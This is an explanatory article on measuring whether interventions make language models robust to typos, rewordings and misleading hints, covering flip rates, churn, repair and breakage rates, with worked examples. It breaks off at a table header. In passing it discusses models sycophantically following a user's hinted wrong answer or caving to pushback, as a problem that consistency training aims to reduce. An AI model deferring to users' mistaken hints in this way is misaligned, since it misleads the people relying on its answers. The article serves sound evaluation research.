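# Measuring changes that make a model robust to perturbed inputs: answer flips, net accuracy and KL divergence

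## What is compared when a model is made more robust to perturbed inputs?

A large language model's answer to a question can depend on changes to the input that should not matter, such as a typo, a different choice of words, or a remark about which answer the user favours. Developers can make a model less sensitive to these perturbations by training it further, altering its internal computation, or cleaning up the text before the model reads it. Any of these steps can also disrupt answers that were fine before. To test whether a step worked, an evaluator compares the model before the change, the *base model*, with the model after it, the *modified model*, by asking both the same questions with and without the perturbation.

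### Perturbed inputs

A *clean input* is the original question. A *perturbed input* is a version of it with a change, such as a typo, a rewording or a misleading hint, that should leave the correct answer the same. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates typos with the question "Which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface?" Hitting a neighbouring key turns "explains" into "expkains", and swapping two letters turns "melted" into "meltde". A rewording might be "Which option gives the best reason for the ice melting more quickly on metal?" A misleading hint is added to the question without changing its wording. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2+2?", where option A is 5 and option B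 is 4.

The effects can be large. Zhu and colleagues damaged one word in ten in GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with publicly available weights, fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding "um" and "you know" only lowered it to 84.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a larger model, lost an average of 9.3 percentage points across four benchmarks with neighbouring-key errors, and 14.7 points when its extended reasoning was switched on. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five paraphrases. On average, a model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

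Researchers need to check that a perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged, because otherwise a model can look fragile when the question itself has changed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) passed every paraphrase through two automatic filters for meaning, then asked people to judge about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement across datasets. Typos can also change the question. Zhu and colleagues found that when a character swap in GSM8K landed on a numeral, a previously correct answer turned wrong 77% of the time, against 33% otherwise. A model that reads 41 instead of 14 has a different problem to solve, and its answer to that problem may be correct.

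Some studies use harsher perturbations that may change the meaning of the text. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests typos and synonyms, but also random replacement of words or word pieces and shuffling of their order. In the paper's data, which perturbation is stronger depends on the measure. Replacing 30% of the word pieces or 30% of the whole words changed the text that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, went on to write by almost the same amount (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the average negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model, rose from 3.9 to 8.6 with word pieces replaced and only to 7.4 with whole words replaced.

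### Interventions

An *intervention* is any change developers make to a model or its input handling so that perturbed inputs affect its answers less. The main kinds differ in which part of the system they change.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, fine-tuned three small models to restate each question, write a paraphrase of it, and check that the same option is still the answer.

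Consistency training is fine-tuning in which the model supplies its own targets. Irpan and colleagues first describe a version in which the base model answers the clean question and is then trained to give the same answer when the question comes with a hint. A second version matches the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of its words. Neither version needs an answer key, so neither corrects the answers that the model gets wrong on clean questions.

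Steering acts on the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to them, and leaves the trained weights alone.

A cleaning step, such as a spell-checker, repairs the input before the model sees it. This repair can lower accuracy. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, rewrite damaged prompts before answering them. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, accuracy under neighbouring-key errors fell from 73% without the repair to 13% with it, because the rewriting changed parts of the passage that the question depended on. The evaluator therefore treats the cleaner as part of the modified model and scores the two together.

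### From probabilities to answers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the *next-token probability distribution*. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can read the model's answer directly from this distribution. Lunardi and colleagues told each model to reply with only the number of an option and took the token with the highest probability as its answer.

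Suppose a model gives option 2 a probability of 0.48, option 3 a probability of 0.45, and the remaining options a total of 0.07, so it answers 2. A typo that shifts the first two probabilities to 0.46 and 0.47 changes the answer to 3, although the distribution is nearly the same. A different perturbation could raise option 2 from 0.48 to 0.95, a large shift, without changing the answer. *Accuracy*, the share of questions on which the answer matches the key, depends only on whether the top option is correct.

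### The four runs

Testing two models on two versions of each question takes four runs. The examples from here on use an invented test set of 1,000 questions, each with a clean and a perturbed version. The base model answers 800 of the clean versions and 700 of the perturbed versions correctly.

| | Clean inputs | Perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 800 correct | 700 correct |
| Modified model | compare with 800: side effects | compare with 700: benefit |

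Comparing the base and modified models on perturbed inputs (the right-hand column) measures the benefit of the intervention. Comparing them on clean inputs (the left-hand column) measures its side effects, since those inputs have no perturbation to correct. Comparing clean with perturbed inputs within one model (a row) measures that model's sensitivity.

The base model's sensitivity here is a net drop of 100 correct answers, or 10 percentage points. The number of *perturbation-caused errors*, questions that the base model answers correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, could be anywhere from 100 to 300. It is 100 if no question changes from wrong to right, and 300 if all 200 questions that the model misses when clean become right when perturbed. Real models' answers change in both directions. Faghih and colleagues, who tested 13 models on four benchmarks, report that rewording typically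 moved accuracy by 0 to 5 points, while up to 23% of questions changed between correct and incorrect.

Even when the goal is a less sensitive model, reporting only its sensitivity before and after a change can mislead. An experiment by Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, shows how. They identified the neurons in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond most specifically to typos, then switched off the top 0.5% of them. The purpose was diagnosis, and nobody expected the model to improve. The task was to name a word from its definition ("a young swan" should give "cygnet"). They used only items that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy on clean inputs starts at 100%.

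The smallest Gemma 2 model scored 100% on clean definitions and 86% on definitions with a typo. Switching off the typo neurons lowered these scores to 84% and 73%. The gap between clean and perturbed accuracy narrowed from 14 points to 11, so the model would look more robust if sensitivity were the only measure, even though it lost 16 points on clean inputs and 13 on perturbed ones. Switching off randomly chosen neurons instead changed neither score by more than 2 points.

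A model can have low sensitivity and still answer poorly, even if nobody has damaged it. For example, a model that always picks option 1 is perfectly consistent, even when that option is wrong. Lunardi and colleagues found that among the models they tested with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among the larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

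Some studies of interventions report figures that do not fit the grid. Irpan and colleagues score hinted questions by how often the model avoids the wrong answer that the user suggested, and unmodified questions by accuracy. These scores are sensible measures of benefit and side effects, but they are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other does not give a sensitivity. Choi's accuracy figure pools the original question with its two paraphrases, which merges the two columns. On mathematics questions, the typical spread of the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy over the three versions of a question fell from about 0.26 to 0.20, after conversion from Choi's logarithmic score. Its pooled accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 68.5%, but the pooled figure does not show whether the loss was on the original wordings, the paraphrases or both. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, changed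 in the opposite direction on the same questions, with accuracy rising from 34.4% to 40.5% and the spread widening slightly.

### Two meanings of "flip rate"

Much of this literature reports a "flip rate", and the phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

The older comparison comes from image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-P, a benchmark of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. The paper defines "flip probability" as the share of steps at which a classifier's prediction changes. For sequences of random noise, it compares each frame with the clean first frame instead of the previous one. The "flip rate" is the classifier's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an early image classifier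 used as the baseline. Both measures compare one model's predictions on two inputs, and neither requires knowing what the image shows.

Researchers on language models still measure flips within one model, but define them more loosely. Faghih and colleagues use "prediction flip rate" for both the share of correctly answered questions on which the model's majority answer over the paraphrases is wrong and the share of wrongly answered questions on which it is right. *Who Flips?* (2026) measures how often models abandon an answer when they meet a counterargument, and reports rates that differ by as much as 80 points between models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) count changes of answer after a user pushes back, and subtract the changes that occur when they replay the same conversation without the pushback. They also point out that a single rate of this kind doesn't distinguish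 a model that corrects itself from one that caves in.

The other meaning involves two models and one input. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves, made, for instance, by storing the weights with fewer bits. They call it a flip when an answer changes from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, between the original and the copy.

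Whether a flip rate of about 13% is good or bad depends on what is compared. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut the share of a medical image-and-text model's predictions that flip under rewording from 74% to 13%, which is a success. Dutta and colleagues found that up to 13.6% of answers flipped between original and compressed models, which they considered a severe divergence that the nearly unchanged accuracy did not reflect.

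The two quantities also conflict, because making a model's answers more consistent across wordings requires changing some of them. If the base model gives different answers to two wordings and the modified model gives the same answer to both, the modified model must disagree with the base model on at least one wording. Going from 74% to 13% therefore requires a changed answer, on some wording, for at least 61% of the items.

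From here on, a *flip* is a change in the answer from one model to another on the same input. A *wrong-to-right flip* is an item that the base model answers wrongly and the modified model answers correctly. A *right-to-wrong flip*, or negative flip, is the reverse. If the base model answers one of the 1,000 questions correctly when it is clean but wrongly when it is perturbed, that is a perturbation-caused error. If the modified model answers the perturbed version correctly, that is a wrong-to-right flip on the perturbed input.

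### Capability and distance

Dutta and colleagues draw a further distinction that applies to every cell of the grid. *Capability measures* assess how good a model is. They include accuracy and perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text. If the base model and the modified model each get 800 clean questions right, their accuracy is the same, whether or not they are the same 800 questions. *Distance measures* assess how different the modified model is from the base model. They include flips, which compare only the two models' final answers, and KL divergence, which compares their whole probability distributions.

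For compression, the best possible distance is zero, because the user wants a smaller copy that behaves like the original. For a robustness intervention, a distance of zero on perturbed inputs would mean that it had done nothing. On clean inputs a small distance is usually good, but the base model in the example still misses 200 clean questions, so a larger distance could come from fixing some of them. Irpan and colleagues saw clean accuracy rise by about two standard errors in two of their models after consistency training. Interpreting a distance therefore requires knowing which kind of input it comes from and having a capability measure that shows whether the model got better or worse.

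Dutta and colleagues tested only compression methods. Compression changes a model as a side effect of saving memory or computation, whereas fine-tuning for robustness pushes the model's answers towards a chosen target, so the pattern of changes could well differ.

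## What do flips in each direction show that accuracy hides?

An intervention that raises accuracy on perturbed questions usually corrects some answers and makes others wrong. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between these two counts, so the same gain can come from a few corrections or from hundreds of flips that mostly cancel out. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator compares the results of the original and modified models on each question.

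### The four outcomes

Each question, on a given input, has one of four outcomes. The letters stand for the number of questions in each cell.

| | Modified model correct | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model correct | *a* (stays right) | *b* (right-to-wrong flip) |
| Base model wrong | *c* (wrong-to-right flip) | *d* (stays wrong) |

With *N* questions in total, the base model's accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/*N* and the modified model's is (*a* + *c*)/*N*. Subtracting the first from the second removes *a*, which leaves:

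- net accuracy change = (*c* − *b*)/*N*
- churn = (*c* + *b*)/*N*

The wrong-to-right rate is *c*/*N* and the right-to-wrong rate is *b*/*N*. Net change and churn together determine both rates. The wrong-to-right rate is (churn + net change)/2, and the right-to-wrong rate is (churn − net change)/2.

The same net change can come from very different amounts of churn. In the running example, the base model answers 700 of the 1,000 perturbed questions correctly. A net gain of 40 correct answers could come from as few as 40 repairs with no breakages, or from at most 300 repairs with 260 breakages, so churn could be anywhere from 4% to 56%.

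Suppose interventions A and B both raise the number of correct answers from 700 to 740. A repairs 50 answers and breaks 10, while B repairs 170 and breaks 130.

| On the 1,000 perturbed questions | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays right | 690 | 570 |
| Right-to-wrong flips | 10 | 130 |
| Wrong-to-right flips | 50 | 170 |
| Stays wrong | 250 | 130 |
| Net accuracy change | +4.0 points | +4.0 points |
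| Churn | 6% | 30% |
| Share of base errors repaired | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Share of base successes broken | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| Share of the modified model's errors that are new | 3.8% | 50% |

B changes the correctness of five times as many answers as A. It also corrects many more errors, so an evaluator who looked only at wrong-to-right flips would prefer it.

### Repair and breakage rates

Two rows of the table are *conditional rates*, which use only part of the test set as their denominator. The repair rate, *c*/(*c* + *d*), is the share of the base model's errors that the modified model corrects. The breakage rate, *b*/(*a* + *b*), is the share of the base model's correct answers that the modified model gets wrong. They determine the net change as follows:

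net accuracy change = repair rate × base error rate − breakage rate × base accuracy

The base model is right more often than it is wrong, so breaking 1% of its correct answers affects more answers than repairing 1% of its errors. On the perturbed questions, where it gets 700 right and 300 wrong, accuracy rises only if the repair rate is more than 2.3 times the breakage rate. On the clean questions, where it gets 800 right and 200 wrong, the repair rate has to be more than 4 times the breakage rate. An intervention that repairs 15% of errors and breaks 5% of correct answers in both sets would therefore gain 10 answers on the perturbed questions (45 − 35) and lose 10 on the clean ones (30 − 40).

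Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, evaluate a robustness intervention with a similar pair of rates. They steer the activations of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to counteract small alterations such as a slight shift in exposure. They score the method separately on alterations that had changed the model's answer and those that had not. Both rates use the model's own answer to the original image as the reference, whether or not it was correct, so they measure how often steering recovers or preserves that answer, not how often it repairs wrong answers or breaks correct ones.

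Steering restored 64.5% of the changed answers and preserved 87.9% of the unchanged ones when Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, answered physics questions about images with shifted exposure. The paper combines these rates with the rate for unaltered images in a harmonic mean, which ignores how common each group is. At these rates, steering restores more answers than it disturbs only if the exposure shift changes more than about 16% of answers. Jung and colleagues report that exposure shifts flipped 47.6% of this model's answers but only 9.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which they did not test steering. If steering had the same two rates on GPT-5.5, it would leave more answers changed than doing nothing.

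### The rate and impact of new errors

Counting right-to-wrong flips separately comes from research on updating image classifiers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the *negative flip rate* as *b*/*N*, the share of all items that flip from right to wrong. They show that it can be large even when nobody has tried to change the model's behaviour. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, but differed on 10.4% of the images. Assuming an equal split between the two directions, Yan and colleagues put the negative flip rate at 5.2%. Even replacing AlexNet with a far more accurate network turned about 3% of the answers from right to wrong.

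The negative flip rate cannot exceed the modified model's total error rate, which makes it hard to compare an easy test with a difficult one. Yan and colleagues therefore also divide it by the product of the base model's accuracy and the modified model's error rate, which is the negative flip rate one would expect if the two models' errors were independent. A relative rate of 100% means that knowing where the base model failed doesn't help predict where the modified model will. In the running example, A has a relative rate of 5.5% and B has one of 71%. Yan and colleagues measured about 30% for two independently trained copies of a small image classifier. Image classification and question answering are different tasks, but one would not ordinarily expect a modified model that shares most of its weights with the base model to differ from it more than an independently trained copy does.

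*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler adjustment, the *negative flip impact*. It divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate, giving *b*/(*b* + *d*) in the notation above. This is the share of the new model's errors made on inputs that the old model answered correctly. The last row of the table shows it for A and B.

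Cai and colleagues measured what share of an updated model's errors were new, meaning that the old model had handled those inputs correctly. They tested programs that turn sentences into grammatical trees or into structured commands for a virtual assistant. When they replaced the command parser's language model with a larger one, exact-match accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but 25% of the remaining errors were new. These new errors affected 3.3% of all sentences, so the new parser must have corrected the old one's errors on about 4.6%. Even when they retrained a grammar parser with just a different random seed, about 10% of its errors were new when they scored whole sentences.

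Negative flip impact can mislead when the modified model makes few errors. An intervention that repaired all 300 of the base model's errors on the perturbed questions and broke 10 correct answers would have 99% accuracy. Its negative flip impact would be 100%, because all 10 remaining errors would be new, but its breakage rate would be 1.4%, the same as A's. Evaluators should therefore report the number of new errors alongside the negative flip impact.

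### Changes from one wrong answer to another

In the two-by-two table, a question counts as "stays wrong" even if the model switches from one wrong option to another. Dutta and colleagues exclude these switches from their flip measure for two reasons. Two wrong free-text answers rarely match exactly, so counting every mismatch would inflate the total. On multiple-choice questions, users may not care which wrong option the model picked. Including these switches would have raised the paper's flip figures by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

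Leaving out changes from one wrong answer to another can hide the main effect of a robustness intervention. Suppose the correct answer to a question is B. The base model answers C when the question is clean and A when the user favours A. After the intervention, the model answers C both times. The hint no longer influences the answer, as the developers intended, but neither flip count changes because both models are wrong on the hinted version. Consistency training could well produce cases like this, since its targets are the model's own clean answers.

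Harm can go unrecorded in the same way. If the base model ignores the hint and answers C, while the modified model follows it and answers A, the intervention has made the model more suggestible on that question without creating a flip.

A measure that counts every change of answer has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't distinguish a lost correct answer from a swap between two wrong ones. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) compares each model's answers on clean and perturbed inputs. Under one kind of perturbation, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed their answer on about 19.5% of questions, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT-4.1-Nano's by 8. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen switching more often between wrong labels. These figures alone would also fit Qwen losing just as many correct answers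 as GPT-4.1-Nano but changing more wrong answers to right ones. Reporting right-to-wrong, wrong-to-right and wrong-to-wrong changes separately would show which explanation is correct.

### How often equal accuracy conceals changed answers

The largest body of evidence on flips between two models comes from compression, mainly *quantization* (storing the weights with fewer bits). Dutta and colleagues contrast 13.6% flipped answers with accuracy changes of 0 to 2%. However, the 13.6% comes from a compressed copy of Llama2-7b, a small Meta model, that lost 2.4 points on MMLU, so the drop in accuracy did reflect some of the change in that case.

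In the paper's data, a 4-bit copy of the same model scored exactly the same as the original on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, although 6.1% of its answers had flipped. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, an 8-bit copy of Cohere's R+ model also matched the original's score of 69.5%, although 12.4% of its answers had flipped. Dutta and colleagues found fewer flips on easier tests and, generally, with larger models.

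Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in public question-by-question results. The data covered 1,707 pairings of a model and a task, each comparing a compressed model with its original. In 145 pairings the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The median churn among the 145 was 7.2%. Across all 1,707 pairings, the median churn was 12.0%, and the median change in accuracy, ignoring its direction, was 2.2 points.

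Better compression reduced both churn and the change in accuracy, but churn remained about five times as large. For community-made copies of models from 2023, median churn was 13.7% and the median accuracy change was 2.6 points. For one vendor's more recent releases, the figures were 4.8% and 0.9 points.

Singh's collection is large but not representative, because it consists of models that somebody chose to submit to a public leaderboard and models whose vendor published its own results. Many of the tests are also short, which makes identical scores more likely by chance. In the most extreme case with identical accuracy, 34 of 198 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

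In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) report a similar cancellation on a longer test. They compressed reward models, which score candidate answers so that developers can select among them or train other models. The test, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and a decision is correct if the model gives the better one the higher score. After 4-bit compression of a model with about 1 billion parameters, 60 decisions changed from correct to wrong and 59 from wrong to correct. Accuracy fell by one decision, from 88.41% to 88.38%. Each decision has only two outcomes, so a wrong decision cannot change to a different wrong one, and these 119 flips are all the changes.

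Flips can also cancel out within a single model, as the rewording results of Faghih and colleagues showed. *perturber* (2026), a paper on a tool for generating altered text, reports that replacing words with easily confused ones left accuracy on a school science test nearly unchanged in every model tested, although around fifty answers changed in each. A perturbation that barely changes accuracy may therefore still cause many errors that an intervention could repair.

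The nearest evidence on robustness interventions comes from image classifiers. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied updates that replace a classifier with one more robust to *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. They count a "robustness negative flip" when a search over alterations within a fixed limit finds one that fools the new model but none that fools the old one. They run the search separately for each model, so the two models may face different altered versions of the same image, whereas the definition used here compares them on the same input.

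Angioni and colleagues found that when images were perturbed, classifiers with higher overall robustness than their predecessors still got some wrong that the older ones had got right. So an update can improve robustness overall and still cause right-to-wrong flips on perturbed inputs. This experiment doesn't show how often such flips occur when developers train language models to resist typos, rewordings or hints.

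### Why opposite flips nearly cancel

Wrong-to-right flips are about as common as right-to-wrong flips, which is surprising at first. Most models answer more questions correctly than incorrectly on these tests, so they have more correct answers to lose. Also, switching from a correct answer to any other option makes it wrong, while a wrong answer becomes right only if the model switches to the one correct option. Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance by the *margin*, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choice. Their results for the 4-bit copy of Llama2-70b on MMLU show each step of this explanation. The last two rows are calculated from their published figures.

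| | Base model correct | Base model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| Average margin | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Share of these answers that changed | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Changed answers, as a share of all questions | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Flips, as a share of all questions | 3.2% | 2.4% |

The model tends to be less certain when it is wrong, so its wrong answers have smaller margins over the next option, and the slight shifts in probability from compression are more likely to swap the two. Compression changes 13.2% of wrong answers but only 5.0% of right ones. Although there are fewer wrong answers to begin with, more of them change: 4.9% of all questions, against 3.2% for right answers.

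Some wrong answers change to another wrong option. If wrong answers changed at random among the three remaining options, one in three of those changes would give the correct answer. Here about half do, because the correct answer is often close behind the model's first choice. Overall, 2.4% of answers change from wrong to correct and 3.2% from correct to wrong, a net loss of 0.8 points.

The same reasoning applies to the reward-model results, but it is simpler because each decision has only one wrong option. Before compression, the 1-billion-parameter model in the example above made about 7.6 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones. Compression changed 2.3% of the correct decisions and 17% of the wrong ones, so wrong decisions were about 7.5 times as likely to change. Because these two ratios are almost equal, the flips in each direction almost cancel.

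Shewale and colleagues also propose a formula for the probability that a decision flips. They treat compression as adding random noise to the margin, which in their case is the difference between the two answers' scores. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a decision with margin *m* flips with probability Φ(−|*m*|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of σ would flip 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ about 2% of the time. In the 30 combinations of reward model and compression method they tested, between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ, and the formula predicted somewhat too many flips in every combination. For models that judge by choosing between the verdicts "A" and "B", it predicted too few flips in two of six cases (in one, 24% predicted and 38% observed).

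Flips in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel. In the paper's main results, right-to-wrong flips outnumbered wrong-to-right flips for all 24 combinations of reward model and compression method, by margins ranging from 60 against 59 to 142 against 43. The models were 88% to 95% accurate before compression, so they had few wrong answers that could become right.

The balance also depends on the inputs. In a separate test, reward models scored each correct solution to a mathematics problem against three wrong solutions that another model had written to be persuasive. One compression method produced 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones across four reward models. A different compression method, tested on a different family of reward models, produced 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones. An evaluator therefore cannot infer which kind of flip will be more common on perturbed inputs from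 which is more common on clean ones.

### Whether the margin explanation applies to robustness training

This explanation partly applies to perturbed inputs too. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French inputs and found that correct answers turned wrong most often among the quarter of items with the smallest original margins. This supports the idea that typos and similar edits mostly change close decisions, although the study compared one model's answers on two inputs rather than the answers of two models.

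Small margins explain flips less well when developers replace a model with a new version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six version updates of open-weight models and found that the old model's low confidence in its answers only partly explained right-to-wrong flips, and explained less on harder tasks. In image classification, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that updates can also cause errors on images the old model classified correctly with high confidence, for instance when the image contains a misleading cue.

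A robustness intervention is more like an update than random noise, because training pushes the answers in a chosen direction. If it works, wrong-to-right flips should clearly outnumber right-to-wrong flips on the perturbed inputs. Near-equal numbers would suggest that the intervention mostly disturbed close decisions. B's 170 wrong-to-right and 130 right-to-wrong flips look closer to that pattern than A's 50 and 10.

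Misleading hints may also mean that wrong answers no longer tend to have small margins. A hint can make a model confident in the wrong answer, and a small, undirected disturbance would then seldom correct it. This expectation is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it by comparing a language model before and after robustness training.

### Is churn damage?

Shewale and colleagues say that high churn does not show that a model has become worse. For example, a flip does no harm if the model was only guessing at that decision. They also used the 1-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 64 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem. The original and compressed versions chose different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, but the final answer differed for only 4.5%.

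Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely matches the task people will use the model for, and that flips are then only a warning that behaviour has changed. In the running example, a user whose questions come from exactly the same mix as the 1,000 test questions, and who values every correct answer equally, has no reason to prefer A to B, because each gives 740 correct answers per thousand.

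The argument depends on the mix of perturbations staying the same. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions contain typos and the other half contain misleading hints. B might repair 120 answers and break 30 among the typos, then repair 50 and break 100 among the hints. Its overall gain would still be 4 points, the average of an 18-point gain on typos and a 10-point loss on hints. A developer who deployed it mainly where users offer hints would get a worse model. A has only 10 right-to-wrong flips, so its accuracy on the hints would drop by at most 2 points, even if all 10 fell there and none of its repairs did. Churn limits how far the result on any part of the test set can differ from the overall result.

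Dutta and colleagues also offer direct evidence that flips on a benchmark accompany worse performance on other tasks. They gave the original and compressed models MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversational tasks, and had GPT-4 score the replies out of ten. The original Llama2-70b scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Among the larger models, those with more MMLU flips tended to lose more on MT-Bench. They also read a sample of the replies and judged the compressed model's clearly worse, though they call this judgment subjective.

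GPT-4's scores are noisy, which weakens this evidence. One compressed version of Llama2-70b had flips on 0.26% of MMLU questions and lost 0.2 points in GPT-4's scoring. The version with the most flips (5.65%) lost 0.4 points, less than a version with 4.3%, which lost 0.6. Some compressed versions of the smaller models scored higher than their originals, by as much as 0.35 points, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's scoring. Noise of that size would account for some of the losses too.

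Some flips may come from how the final answer is extracted rather than from a change in the model's ability. Singh changed only the rule that extracts final answers from one uncompressed model's written GSM8K solutions, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. An intervention that changes how a model words its solutions could therefore cause flips in either direction without changing any of its final answers. Reading a sample of the flipped answers is a simple way to check for this.

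### When a new error costs more than a repair gains

Net accuracy gives repaired and broken answers equal weight. An evaluator can instead choose *k*, the number of wrong-to-right flips needed to offset one right-to-wrong flip. An intervention with *c* wrong-to-right flips and *b* right-to-wrong flips then has a value of *c* − *kb*, which is 50 − 10*k* for A and 170 − 130*k* for B. The two values are equal when *k* is 1. When *k* is 2, A is worth 30 repairs and B is worth −90. B has a positive value only if *k* is below about 1.3, and A only if *k* is below 5.

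One reason to set *k* above 1 is that people rely on what already works. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo software that starts to mislabel old pictures after an update, which users experience as a step backwards even if the software makes fewer errors overall. Cai and colleagues describe a virtual assistant that no longer understands a user's favourite way of asking about traffic. People may have learned to avoid or double-check the questions a model gets wrong, but a new error appears where they had stopped checking. Software that processes the model's output can have the same problem, and Yan and colleagues say this risk is why organisations update trained models only occasionally.

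New errors do even more harm in security applications. In an example from Angioni and colleagues, an updated malware detector misses a malicious program that the previous version caught, which can lead to an infected computer. Attackers can also look for such errors and exploit them repeatedly, so an error that affects one item in a thousand on the test set may be far more common in practice.

Sometimes *k* should be 1 or lower. A newly deployed model has no users who depend on the base model's answers. If the base model's errors under perturbation are especially harmful, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief about a dangerous dose of medicine, repairing one of them could matter more than several correct answers to trivia questions. When some errors are this much more harmful than others, a single *k* for all flips is too crude, and the evaluator would do better to weight each question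 by the harm a wrong answer would cause.

Developers can also try to reduce right-to-wrong (negative) flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on examples that the old model classified correctly. When the old and new models were two training runs of the same network, the penalty lowered the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new model's error rate hardly changed (30.5% instead of 30.3%). *MUSCLE* (2024) reduced negative flips in language model updates by training a small additional component, and mostly kept the gains in accuracy. The improvement was greatest for updates that changed accuracy little, which also had the most negative flips. Angioni and colleagues applied the weighted penalty to adversarial examples and reported fewer new failures on both these and unaltered images.

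## How can a real gain in robustness be told from a loss on clean inputs?

Researchers often summarise a model's robustness as the gap between its accuracy on clean and perturbed inputs. This gap can be a misleading way to compare a model before and after an intervention, because it narrows if either perturbed accuracy rises or clean accuracy falls.

Suppose that, in the running example, intervention C lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 74% and raises perturbed accuracy from 70% to 72%. The table compares C with intervention A, which we assume leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

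| | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 12.5% |
| Intervention A | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 7.5% |
| Intervention C | 74% | 72% | 2 points | 2.7% |

The gap between clean and perturbed accuracy narrows by the gain on perturbed inputs plus the loss on clean ones. C narrows it by 8 points, of which 6 come from lower accuracy on clean inputs and 2 from higher accuracy on perturbed ones. C has a smaller gap than A, although A is more accurate on both kinds of input.

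The *relative drop* is the gap divided by clean accuracy. Researchers use it to compare models that start from different accuracy levels, but it has the same flaw as the gap, because it falls whenever clean accuracy shrinks by a larger proportion than perturbed accuracy. If C had left perturbed accuracy at 70%, its relative drop would still have fallen, to 5.4%. In the experiment by Tsuji and colleagues, switching off typo neurons lowered the relative drop from 14% to 13%, although both accuracy scores fell.

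Both measures can also worsen when an intervention improves accuracy on both clean and perturbed inputs. If clean accuracy rises from 80% to 88% and perturbed accuracy from 70% to 75%, the gap widens from 10 to 13 points and the relative drop rises from 12.5% to 14.8%.

Whether C is worth using depends on the share of inputs in real use that are perturbed. C gains 2 points of accuracy on perturbed inputs and loses 6 on clean ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than 75% of inputs contain perturbations like those in the test.

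### Clean accuracy does not predict robustness

Real models can differ in the same way. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested how well 41 small open-weight models could assign each of 500 voice-assistant requests to one of 60 purposes, such as setting an alarm. They then added random typos to the requests and recorded how many points of accuracy each model lost. The accuracy with typos below is the clean score minus that loss.

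| Model | Clean | With typos | Gap |
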